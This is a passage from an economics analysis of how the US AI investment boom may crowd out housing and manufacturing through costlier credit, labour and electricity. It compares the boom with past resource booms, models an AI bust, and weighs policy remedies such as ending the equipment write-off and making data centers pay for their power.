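Australia's mining boom is a better guide, because it was national and very large. The world price of the country's mining exports more than tripled in the ten years to 2012, and mining investment rose from 2% of GDP to 8%. *The Effect of the Mining Boom on the Australian Economy* (Downes, Hanslow and Tulip, Reserve Bank of Australia, 2014) uses a model of the whole economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. In the model, the boom had by 2013 raised households' real disposable income per person by 13% and real wages by 6%, and lowered unemployment by about 1.25 percentage points. It also made the Australian dollar much stronger, which reduced manufacturing output by roughly 5%. The loss would have been greater if miners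 hadn't bought so much from local factories.

Mining investment then fell steeply, and Slok's two sectors fared differently. The Reserve Bank cut its policy rate from 4.75% in 2011 to 1.5% in 2016, and homebuilding reached a record. The Australian dollar lost about a third of its value against the US dollar, which should have helped carmakers, but it fell too late to save them. Ford, Toyota and Holden closed their last Australian car plants in 2016 and 2017. The mining boom was at most one cause of the closures, because the industry had struggled for decades with a small home market and falling tariffs.

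In *The Implications of Natural Resource Exports for Nonresource Trade*, Harding and Venables (2016) studied 41 resource-exporting countries from 1970 to 2006. For each additional dollar of resource exports, a country's other exports fell by 74 cents and its imports rose by 23 cents. When the resource runs out, the country has to win back the customers its other exporters lost. The United States has no comparable windfall from AI exports, so it should have much less to win back than South Korea or Taiwan.

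Norway fared better than these figures suggest. In *Boom or Gloom?*, Bjørnland and Thorsrud (2016) used a statistical model of many industries in Norway and Australia to separate the effects of growing resource production from those of world demand and commodity prices. They found that a booming resource sector raised productivity in other industries too, though businesses that sell only at home grew faster than exporters.

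Places that depended on one boom have done worse. Jacobsen and Parker (2016), in *The Economic Aftermath of Resource Booms*, followed counties in the American West through the oil and gas boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s. The boom brought jobs and higher incomes, but after it ended, joblessness stayed high and incomes stayed low for a long time.

Damage seems to last when an industry loses something it can't quickly replace, such as a car plant and its nearby suppliers, or when a place has grown to serve a boom and has few other industries. Closing a factory would add to the damage by ending the improvements that come from learning by doing. Homebuilding is less at risk of lasting damage, because an electrician who has spent three years wiring data centers can still wire a house.

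### Does AI make other industries more productive?

A gas boom raises a furniture factory's costs and gives it nothing in return except perhaps cheaper fuel. An AI boom can raise its costs too, but it might also give the factory better software and faster design work. If wages are a fifth of the factory's total costs and rise by 5%, the factory needs to save only 1% of its total costs elsewhere to break even.

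Slok sees no such savings yet. His October 24 note, Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, concludes that AI has brought no financial gain to the rest of corporate America. According to Lichtenberg, Slok's evidence is that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the "Magnificent 7", the largest tech companies, but are flat across the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Slok also finds no lift from AI in the San Francisco Fed's estimate of total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital that go into it. The estimate adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines.

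The flat margins are weaker evidence than they seem, because competition can pass the gains from AI on to customers. If every trucking company saves 2% by using AI to plan its routes, they may all have to cut their prices, leaving margins the same. Price cuts don't explain flat revenue per worker as easily, because adjusting for inflation should turn lower prices into higher real revenue. But an average over 493 companies can hide large gains at a few of them.

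In *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026), Slok also points to slower growth in what companies spend on tokens, the small units of text by which AI providers charge. He says that venture capital backs 80% of the top 1% of AI spenders, which suggests that many are paying with investors' money instead of earnings. The "core economic flaw" he identifies is that supplying additional computing power costs more than it is worth to users.

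According to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond"...*, Slok expects the gains from AI to be delayed because banks, hospitals and drug companies have to redesign their procedures and satisfy privacy rules before they can make full use of it. He thinks many AI shares would fall painfully if the gains took five years instead of five months. A five-year delay is still very different from no payoff. In February, he allowed that AI might follow a J-curve, in which the gains take time to appear in economic data (quoted in Ma, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*).

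Studies of companies support both the gains and the delay. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and less experienced agents gained the most. McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found in census data that manufacturers became less productive at first after adopting AI, but that early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Most of the AI these manufacturers used was of an older kind, for tasks such as predicting when a machine will fail.

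*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is a third of the 4.2% that labor shortages added to homebuilders' costs. Builders will probably gain less than the average company, since current AI can draw up schedules but can't do physical work such as hanging drywall. These studies all measured weaker models than those on sale in December 2026, so they may understate what companies can gain now.

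Official productivity figures have been erratic. Output per hour grew at only a 0.8% rate in the first quarter, according to Musalem. GDP grew at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter, and employers added very few jobs in September. If hiring was that weak throughout the quarter, output per worker must have risen quickly. But one strong quarter can come from factories running at full capacity, an effect the San Francisco Fed's adjustment tries to remove.

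In *Economic Outlook*, Levanon makes the optimistic case that AI has sharply raised what the economy could produce, that workers in sectors exposed to AI are already more productive, and that actual GDP is now catching up. This would help explain why growth held up in 2025 despite tariffs and lower immigration. However, inflation should fall when an economy produces far less than it could, and it rose in 2026.

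Goldman's Jan Hatzius also expects AI investment to pay off eventually, through higher productivity and profits across the economy. As an early sign, Lichtenberg reports that outside manufacturing, industries where more companies use AI have had slower job growth and higher unemployment. That is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if some companies can now do the same work with fewer people. Needing fewer people would also ease the competition for workers, as in Corden and Neary's case of a technology that saves a great deal of labor. But office workers who lose their jobs to AI can't quickly fill electricians' jobs.

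Even if AI pays off, the industries Slok is worried about might not benefit. Liberty Street Economics (2026) warns that large firms adopt AI more readily and that a few of them may keep most of the gains. Homebuilders would then benefit mainly if AI made their customers richer or lowered interest rates.

### What would an overbuilt data center leave behind?

A country that builds too many railways can still use them after the boom, but data centers lose their value much faster because most of the money goes into chips. Suppose a $10 billion data center contains $7.5 billion of chips and servers that lose 25% of their value a year, and a $2.5 billion building that loses 2%, as in the user cost example. It would lose about $1.9 billion of its value in the first year.

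| Years after opening | Chips and servers | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 5 | $1.8 billion | $2.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 10 | $0.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |

A house that loses 2% of its value a year would keep 82% of it after ten years. The table probably overstates how much value an overbuilt data center would keep, because a glut would push down chip prices and few other businesses want a remote, windowless building. Cheap computing power could help other companies for a few years, but only if they have a use for it.

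The power equipment lasts longer. Gas turbines, transmission lines and substations can work for decades, and a factory can use the same electricity as a data center. If AI companies paid for a substation and then left, the next user might get it cheaply. But PJM's July auction attracted very little new generating capacity, so the boom may not leave much behind in that region.

Rapid depreciation also affects how long the strain lasts if the boom doesn't collapse. Under the same assumptions, the owner of that data center would have to spend about $1.9 billion a year to replace what wears out, almost all of it on chips and servers, mostly from abroad. A mature AI industry could therefore need far fewer American construction workers but still a lot of capital.

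### Has AI's boost to growth already peaked?

On October 26 Hatzius told clients that AI's boost to growth would peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman already held this view before investors grew more worried that autumn. Goldman expected AI investment to keep rising quickly, but its share of GDP to rise more slowly. It also expected the tax law's faster write-offs to add less to investment growth than they had in their first year. Goldman estimated that gains in AI shares had led people to spend more, adding about 0.25% of GDP over the past year, and expected this effect to decline.

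Other banks broadly agree, with forecasts for US GDP growth in 2027 ranging from 1.9 to 2.5%, compared with 2.6% in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. JPMorgan's economists, led by Michael Feroli, expect a benign slowdown in AI spending but note that relying on a single source of growth magnifies any worry about it. Goldman expects earnings growth at S&P 500 companies to fall from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Flags Sharp Slowdown In US Corporate Profits* (2026).

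The pressure on other industries can keep rising after AI's boost to growth has peaked. Suppose companies spend $400 billion on AI in the first year, $900 billion in the second, and $1,100 billion in both the third and the fourth. The yearly increase is $500 billion, then $200 billion, then nothing. In the fourth year AI spending no longer adds to growth, but data centers still take as many electricians and as much borrowed money as in the third. If Slok is right about Dutch disease, it could be at its worst when AI has stopped adding to GDP growth.

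Higher interest rates also take time to hurt the economy. Long-term rates in developed countries have risen by about one percentage point on average since early 2026, and Hatzius estimates that this rise will subtract a cumulative 0.6% from GDP if it lasts. He attributes only part of the rise to AI borrowing and also blames large government deficits.

### What if the spending stopped suddenly?

Slok called October's fall in AI share prices "The AI Reset" and asked in the title of his note whether it could expose a stagflationary economy, meaning one with weak growth and high inflation. His November estimate helps explain the fear. He calculates that AI investment supplied 1.3 of the roughly 2 percentage points of growth over three quarters. If so, everything else added only 0.7 points, an annual rate of less than 1%, while prices were rising by more than 3% a year.

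A bulletin from the BIS, an international institution owned by central banks, describes AI as a powerful counterweight to trade tensions and higher energy prices. The tariffs and high oil prices would remain if AI spending stopped.

But Slok's 1.3 points include imported equipment. If three-quarters of the spending went abroad, as Furman assumes for data centers, AI contributed about 0.3 points and the rest of the economy added 1.7, an annual rate of more than 2%, which is ordinary growth rather than stagnation. AI's actual contribution was probably between 0.3 and 1.3 points because Slok also counts software, much of it American.

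Imports also change the effects of a collapse. In August, Slok compared the AI boom with two earlier ones and argued that the faster an investment boom builds, the faster it can reverse. The figures below come from 鲍's article *Apollo首席经济学家：AI烧钱速度创历史之最，警惕“次贷危机式”逆转冲击* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

| Boom | Total rise in share of GDP | Yearly rise at its fastest | What followed |
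|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, late 1990s | 0.4 points | 0.15 points | A very mild recession |
| Housing, mid-1990s to 2005 | 2.2 points | 0.5 points | A severe recession |
| AI, 2023 to 2027 (partly forecast) | 2.5 points | 0.85 points | – |

An AI bust would hurt American producers less than the housing bust did if most AI spending goes to imports, although the two look equally dangerous by these figures. Americans do nearly all the work of building American houses, so the housing bust fell on American workers. If AI spending dropped by 2.5% of GDP and three-quarters of it had gone to imports, American producers would lose about 0.6% of GDP, much closer to the loss in the telecom bust. Taiwan and South Korea would bear most of the rest.

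A fall in the stock market could do more harm than the lost construction. At the earlier figure of 2.7 cents of spending per dollar of share wealth, a $10 trillion loss for American households would reduce consumption by $270 billion, or about 0.9% of GDP. In *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem*, Slok (2026) describes how this might begin. Tech companies' cash flows fall short of expectations while their spending commitments and depreciation continue on schedule. Their shares fall and pull down the rest of the market, and the companies have to borrow more just as lenders become more cautious. He concludes that this could cause a recession.

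Some of this had started by late October. According to Ma, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had fallen by more than 30% that month. Insuring its debt against default for five years cost about 11.5% of the insured amount each year, compared with 1.15% for Meta. But spending continued, and borrowers raised another $80 billion for AI in November. The economy's dependence on AI may also grow, since Kotlikoff reports that AI is on track to make up two-thirds of US net domestic investment by 2030.

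The dollar is a further risk, as Slok warned in July. According to Zhitong Finance, most foreign buyers of AI shares hadn't hedged against a fall in the dollar, partly because interest rates are higher in the United States than in other large economies, which makes hedging expensive. Mallika Sachdeva of Deutsche Bank adds that foreigners used to buy more US government bonds in bad times, which supported the dollar when shares fell. Foreign investors drawn by AI might instead sell their shares and hedge whatever they kept, and both would push the dollar down.

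A weaker dollar would help American factories sell abroad, which is how economies normally recover from Dutch disease. It would also make imports more expensive. If the dollar fell enough to raise import prices by 4%, and imports were a tenth of what households buy, consumer prices would rise by 0.4%. The Fed would then be reluctant to cut rates even though the economy was weak. Lenzu, an academic at New York University, warns of a related danger, that adopting AI could at first make companies less efficient while share prices soar. Costs would then rise just as the financial system became more fragile, and a central bank can't fix both problems with one interest rate.

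### How quickly would housing and factories recover?

Credit could be the first thing to recover when the AI boom ends. When the tech boom ended, the Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5% at the start of 2001 to 1.75% by December, and to 1% in 2003. The average mortgage rate fell from about 8% in 2000 to below 6% in 2003. Builders started 1.57 million homes in 2000 and 1.85 million in 2003, so homebuilding grew through the recession. Car sales barely fell, partly because manufacturers offered interest-free loans.

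In *Think Six Months Ahead*, Slok (2026) similarly argued in August that long-term rates would soon be much lower whether AI succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, it would push prices down, and if it failed, investors would move their money from shares into government bonds. His argument about failure is more convincing, since Musalem and Klein have good reasons to think that success could keep rates high. But long-term yields had risen sharply by early October, and in November Slok predicted a policy rate of 6.75%, though a collapse in AI spending would presumably change that forecast.

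The Fed had more room to cut rates in 2001, when inflation was close to 2% and the federal budget had recently been in surplus. In 2026 core inflation is above 3% and the government borrows heavily. Bank of America's economists, led by Aditya Bhave, still expect an AI collapse to force the Fed to cut, according to 凤凰网. But the end of AI borrowing would by itself undo only the part of the rate increase that AI caused, perhaps 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points. Mortgage rates would stay close to 7% until the Fed acted or a recession brought them down, and in a recession some would-be buyers lose their jobs. Lenders would also be more selective. In late 2002, companies with weak credit ratings paid roughly ten percentage points more than the Treasury to borrow, so a small homebuilder might have to wait longer than its customers for cheaper loans.

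Workers could return to homebuilding almost as fast as credit. Crews would stay on data centers already under construction until the owners finished or abandoned them, which would spread the change over a year or more. After that, electricians would need work, and homebuilders could hire them for less than data centers pay now. But homebuilders already have unsold houses, and they would hire more electricians only if sales rose.

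Electricity bills would respond most slowly, at least on PJM's grid, where the latest auction set the price of capacity through May 2029. If AI companies canceled their projects in early 2027, a factory in New Jersey would spend more than two more years paying for power plants meant to serve data centers that might never open. PJM can sell back some of the surplus in smaller auctions before then, which might lower the bill a little.

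The years after 2001 are a discouraging precedent for factories. Manufacturing employment fell from about 17.3 million in 2000 to 14.3 million by the start of 2004. It never returned to its earlier level, even though interest rates were very low, workers were plentiful, and the dollar had begun to fall in 2002. The main reasons had little to do with the tech boom. Factories lost customers to Chinese competitors, whose sales grew quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and automation continued.

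A bust would also hurt different factories from those the boom hurt. Factories that make turbines, generators and cooling equipment have expanded to serve data centers and would lose orders at once, as drillers' suppliers did in the oil counties Allcott and Keniston studied. If a furniture factory in the same town had survived the boom, it could then hire their welders.

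## What could relieve the pressure?

Slok named a remedy in his October note, but it isn't clear what it was. The Stocktwits headline cuts off at "The Only Durable Fix Is…", Apollo's one-sentence summary omits the remedy, and no other outlet appears to have quoted it.

Slok has argued against raising interest rates. Apollo's undated note *The FOMC Is Repeating the ECB's 2011 Mistake* calls a coming increase a "big mistake". It compares the increase to 2011, when the European Central Bank raised rates as the economy was slowing and had to reverse the increase within months. This fits his view that higher rates hurt housing without restraining AI, but it is hard to reconcile with his estimate that the Fed would need a policy rate of 6.75%.

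### More power, workers and chips

On November 25, Slok wrote that China had added roughly 550 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, nearly ten times as much as the United States. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time, so the gap in electricity generated is smaller. The IMF (2026) calls grid investment a central constraint on supply and warns that energy bottlenecks could keep core inflation higher. If so, new power plants would also help homebuyers, because lower inflation would give the Fed less reason to keep interest rates high.

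Most new supply takes years to arrive, however.

| Source of supply | Rough lead time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm or battery | 1–2 years to build | Waiting for a grid connection, often for several years |
| Gas power plant | 5–7 years | A long queue for turbines |
| Long-distance power line | About 10 years | Permits and disputes over the route |
| Electrician | 4–5 years | Apprenticeship |
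| Memory factory | 2–4 years | Construction and specialized machines |

Faster permits would shorten only some of these delays. A developer with a permit for a gas plant still has to wait for a turbine. Solar and wind plants are the quickest to build, but the One Big Beautiful Bill ended tax credits for those that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Building more power plants would also increase the competition for electricians at first.

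Using existing plants better could help sooner. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if large users cut back at peak times. The cuts would total 0.25% of their yearly consumption, equal to shutting down completely for about 22 hours. The estimate doesn't account for local bottlenecks in power lines, so places like Northern Virginia could have room for much less new demand than it suggests.

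Immigration could bring in construction workers faster than training can, and ending job-site raids might bring back some workers who have stayed away, but federal policy is going the other way. Immigrants need housing too, but about three million people build some 1.36 million homes a year in the United States, so a newly arrived builder would add as much housing in a little over two years as one household occupies. For now, builders have unsold houses, so extra workers would do more to lower their costs than to increase the number of homes. Many states also require a license for electricians, the workers data centers need most, which delays new recruits.

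Governments can do little to increase the supply of memory chips in the short run. Micron broke ground on a large site in New York in January 2026 and planned to start production there around 2030. Manufacturers have reason to be cautious about building more, because they lost billions of dollars when memory prices collapsed in 2023. If they all expand now and AI demand weakens, prices could collapse again.

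### What is the tax write-off worth?

Governments could also stop encouraging data centers. Krugman argues that the tax code effectively subsidizes them, especially since the One Big Beautiful Bill permanently allowed companies to write off the full cost of equipment immediately. Under the previous law, companies could have written off only 20% of the cost immediately in 2026, and from 2027 they would have had to spread the entire write-off over several years.

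Suppose a profitable company buys $100 of servers and pays the 21% corporate tax rate. If it deducts the full $100 immediately, it saves $21 in tax that year. If it deducts $20 a year for five years, it saves the same total, but most of the money comes later. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar a year from now is worth about 93 cents today.

| Years after purchase | Tax saved with immediate write-off | Tax saved with five-year depreciation | Value today of the five-year savings |
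|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $21.00 | $4.20 | $4.20 |
| 1 | – | $4.20 | $3.93 |
| 2 | – | $4.20 | $3.67 |
| 3 | – | $4.20 | $3.43 |
| 4 | – | $4.20 | $3.20 |
| Total | $21.00 | $21.00 | $18.43 |

The immediate write-off is therefore worth $2.57, or $1.91 at an interest rate of 5%. (The actual five-year schedule allows larger deductions early on, so the benefit is slightly smaller.) In effect, the government lends the company $16.80 without interest in the first year and gets it back over the next four.

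Goldman expects companies to invest $600 billion in AI in 2026. If three-quarters of that is equipment, the write-off is worth about $12 billion to the companies and lowers their first-year taxes by about $76 billion compared with five-year depreciation. The government has to borrow that $76 billion in the same bond market as everyone else until the companies pay the deferred taxes.

AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* calls for Congress to end the write-off for data center equipment. In the example, the after-tax cost of the servers would rise from $79.00 to $81.57, or about 3%. One more percentage point of interest raises the yearly cost of a chip by about the same percentage, so repeal would work like a rate increase, but without raising costs for homebuyers. But if hyperscalers hardly respond to the Fed's rate increases, as Slok says, they would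 hardly respond to repeal either.

Many economists also object to calling the write-off a subsidy. The $100 a company spends on a machine is a real cost, and making the company wait years to deduct it discourages investment. Carmakers can write off their robots in the same way, and the 2025 law lets manufacturers write off some new factory buildings at once. But a landlord has to spread the cost of an apartment building over 27.5 years. The write-off therefore favors equipment in general over housing, though AI companies benefit most because they buy so much equipment.

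State tax breaks can be worth more. Dozens of states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. At a 6% rate, the exemption saves a company $6 on $100 of servers, or $4.74 after accounting for the income tax deduction it would have taken for the sales tax. States compete for data centers, so a state that ended its exemption alone might lose the next project to a neighbor.

### Making data centers pay for their power

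Several states have written special electricity rules for very large users. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered new data centers above 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need for up to 12 years. A data center that says it needs 100 megawatts but uses only 40 still pays for 85. The rule also makes other customers less likely to have to pay for power lines built to serve a data center that closes early.

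The rule also discourages speculative projects. AEP Ohio had requests for about 30 gigawatts before the rule took effect and about 13 afterwards. Speculative projects matter because PJM's customers are already paying for demand that may never arrive. Virginia's regulator approved similar rules for Dominion Energy's largest customers, with 14-year contracts from January 2027.

A stricter approach is to require data centers to supply their own power. In the earlier auction example, 5 megawatts of new demand raised everyone's price from $30 to $300. If the data centers had built 5 megawatts of new capacity, the price would have stayed at $30.

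But the power has to be new. If the data centers instead contract for 5 megawatts from an existing cheap plant, the other customers still need 100 megawatts and have only 95 cheap ones left, so the price still goes to $300. A contract with an old nuclear plant may therefore look as if a tech company is supplying itself, but it doesn't hold down other people's bills.

In January 2026 the White House and governors in PJM's region urged the grid operator to auction 15-year contracts for new plants and have tech companies pay for them. This would address the developers' complaint that the ordinary auction guarantees a price for only one year. New plants would still have to wait for turbines, and hyperscalers could outbid utilities for those.

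These rules can protect electricity customers without stopping the boom, since power is a small part of what AI companies spend. For the same reason, they would do little for someone who can't afford a mortgage.

### Voters against data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

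A local limit on data centers can keep electricians and land available for other uses nearby, but it may have little effect on electricity bills. If a New Jersey town turns away a data center and the developer builds it in Pennsylvania, the capacity price is the same because both places are on PJM's grid. The company also buys the same chips and sells the same bonds. The town gives up the property tax, which can be a large share of a county's budget.

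Local limits would relieve the national pressure only if so many places adopted them that companies couldn't find enough sites. Long delays could have the same effect, particularly where developers need both a site and a power connection. But local limits would block projects where voters object, which may have little to do with where data centers most harm other industries.

### Why the Norwegian remedy doesn't fit

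The classic treatment for Dutch disease is to save the windfall abroad. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts its oil income in a fund that invests only in other countries. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year. Saving the money abroad keeps the krone lower, which helps Norwegian exporters.

Angeloni thinks the United States can't copy this, because the Dutch state received most of the gas income, while a few private shareholders hold the gains from AI. The hyperscalers still spend far more on AI than they earn from it, so they have no windfall to save yet.

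Even if the government found a way to tax those gains, investing the money abroad would be the wrong remedy. Norway's problem was a strong currency, but Slok's complaint is about expensive borrowing. If the United States sent $100 billion abroad, American homebuilders and carmakers would have $100 billion less to borrow. Investing abroad would suit South Korea better, because it does receive a windfall.

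The Netherlands and Britain also tried to protect their other industries with subsidies. Angeloni thinks protecting manufacturing is possible and "probably desirable" in the US. But he rejects the idea that President Trump's tariffs do this, because their size and the countries and industries they target have little to do with such a strategy. He adds that the administration's unpredictable policies have themselves raised borrowing costs.

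In her New York Times essay, former Biden official Jennifer Harris proposes that the federal government and the Fed offer discounted loans to housing, energy infrastructure, new businesses and important supply chains. A builder who could borrow at 5% instead of 7% would start more houses. But cheap loans don't create more saving, so at full employment someone else has to invest less. By Slok's reasoning, it wouldn't be the hyperscalers. The likely losers are other borrowers who respond to interest rates and don't qualify for the discount, such as a restaurant owner who wants a new kitchen.

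### Smaller government deficits

A smaller deficit avoids this problem because it leaves more of the country's saving for private borrowers. If the government cut its borrowing by 1% of GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year, private investment could rise by up to that amount. Interest rates would fall for both companies and households, so they wouldn't have to compete for cheap loans.

Thomas Laubach, an economist at the Fed, estimated in 2009 that long-term rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. If that works in reverse, a lasting deficit cut of $300 billion a year would offset much or all of the 0.18 to 0.45 points that AI may have added. Using the earlier rule of thumb that each point changes housing starts by 70,000, the cut would lead builders to start about 17,000 more homes a year. AI companies would also pay less interest, but if their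 spending barely responds to rates, most of the extra investment would go to housing and other rate-sensitive sectors.

Higher taxes or lower federal spending would also reduce demand, which helps when inflation is above target but is dangerous if the economy is already weakening. Households would have less money for cars and houses, so some would lose more than they gained from cheaper loans. Investors would also have to believe that the smaller deficits would last.

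The government is relying on growth instead. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026), in *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a meeting of the G20 group of large economies that the only way out of debt was to grow out of it. AI could help by raising incomes and tax revenue. But if that takes years, the government will keep borrowing heavily while AI companies do the same.

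### Does the pressure need relief at all?

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, thinks the government should do nothing. Its article *A Quick Refresher on Markets* responds to Harris's essay by arguing that capital goes wherever investors expect the highest return for the risk. If AI offers more than housing, money should go to AI. If investors turn out to be wrong, returns will fall and the money will go elsewhere. The article also predicts that more capital will come in from abroad when Americans run short of it.

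Corden and Neary's basic model supports this position, because in it a boom makes the country richer even though some industries shrink. The article also accepts part of Slok's argument, that AI may be making capital "more expensive and harder to get", but says nobody has a right to cheap capital. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the money is doing more good in data centers, rather than whether homebuilders are paying more.

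Relief depends partly on subsidies. The write-off and the sales tax exemptions let a data center go ahead even if it earns somewhat less than another project would. The expectation of a bailout could have a similar effect, because lenders who count on one will charge AI companies too little for the risk. Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told senators in June 2026 that a bailout of the AI industry was "arguably already underway".

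Rivalry is another reason to doubt that the highest bidder has the best use for the money. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center and expects it to bring in $12 billion, of which $5 billion comes from customers it takes from a rival. The company would make $2 billion, but only $7 billion of the revenue would be new business, which is less than the data center cost. *Fed Fighting FOMO* (Slok, 2026) and *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* (Bivens) both link AI spending to rivalry among the big companies.

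In August, however, Slok attributed the same spending to both high expected returns and "strategic capacity needs". If expected returns are the main reason, the market is working much as the American Action Forum describes. Rivalry can also benefit the public, because companies competing for customers may offer better AI at a lower price. In the example, customers might gain more than the $3 billion difference.

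Companies may also be overestimating what AI will earn. Myers West cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the industry needs $2 trillion in new revenue by 2030 to pay for its expansion. She also points to Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Its chief operating officer then said the costs were getting harder to justify. The heavy use suggests that Uber's employees found AI useful, but not that it was worth what the company paid.

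The American Action Forum replies that governments also choose badly, citing examples such as Amtrak and the failed solar company Solyndra. Krugman sees a double standard in such lists, because people treat a bad public investment as proof that government can't invest well but dismiss an expensive private mistake. Both objections count against having officials decide how much money should go to AI or housing. They are much weaker against ending a tax break that favors data centers or making a data center pay for the power plants it needs, because neither policy requires officials to know which investment will succeed.
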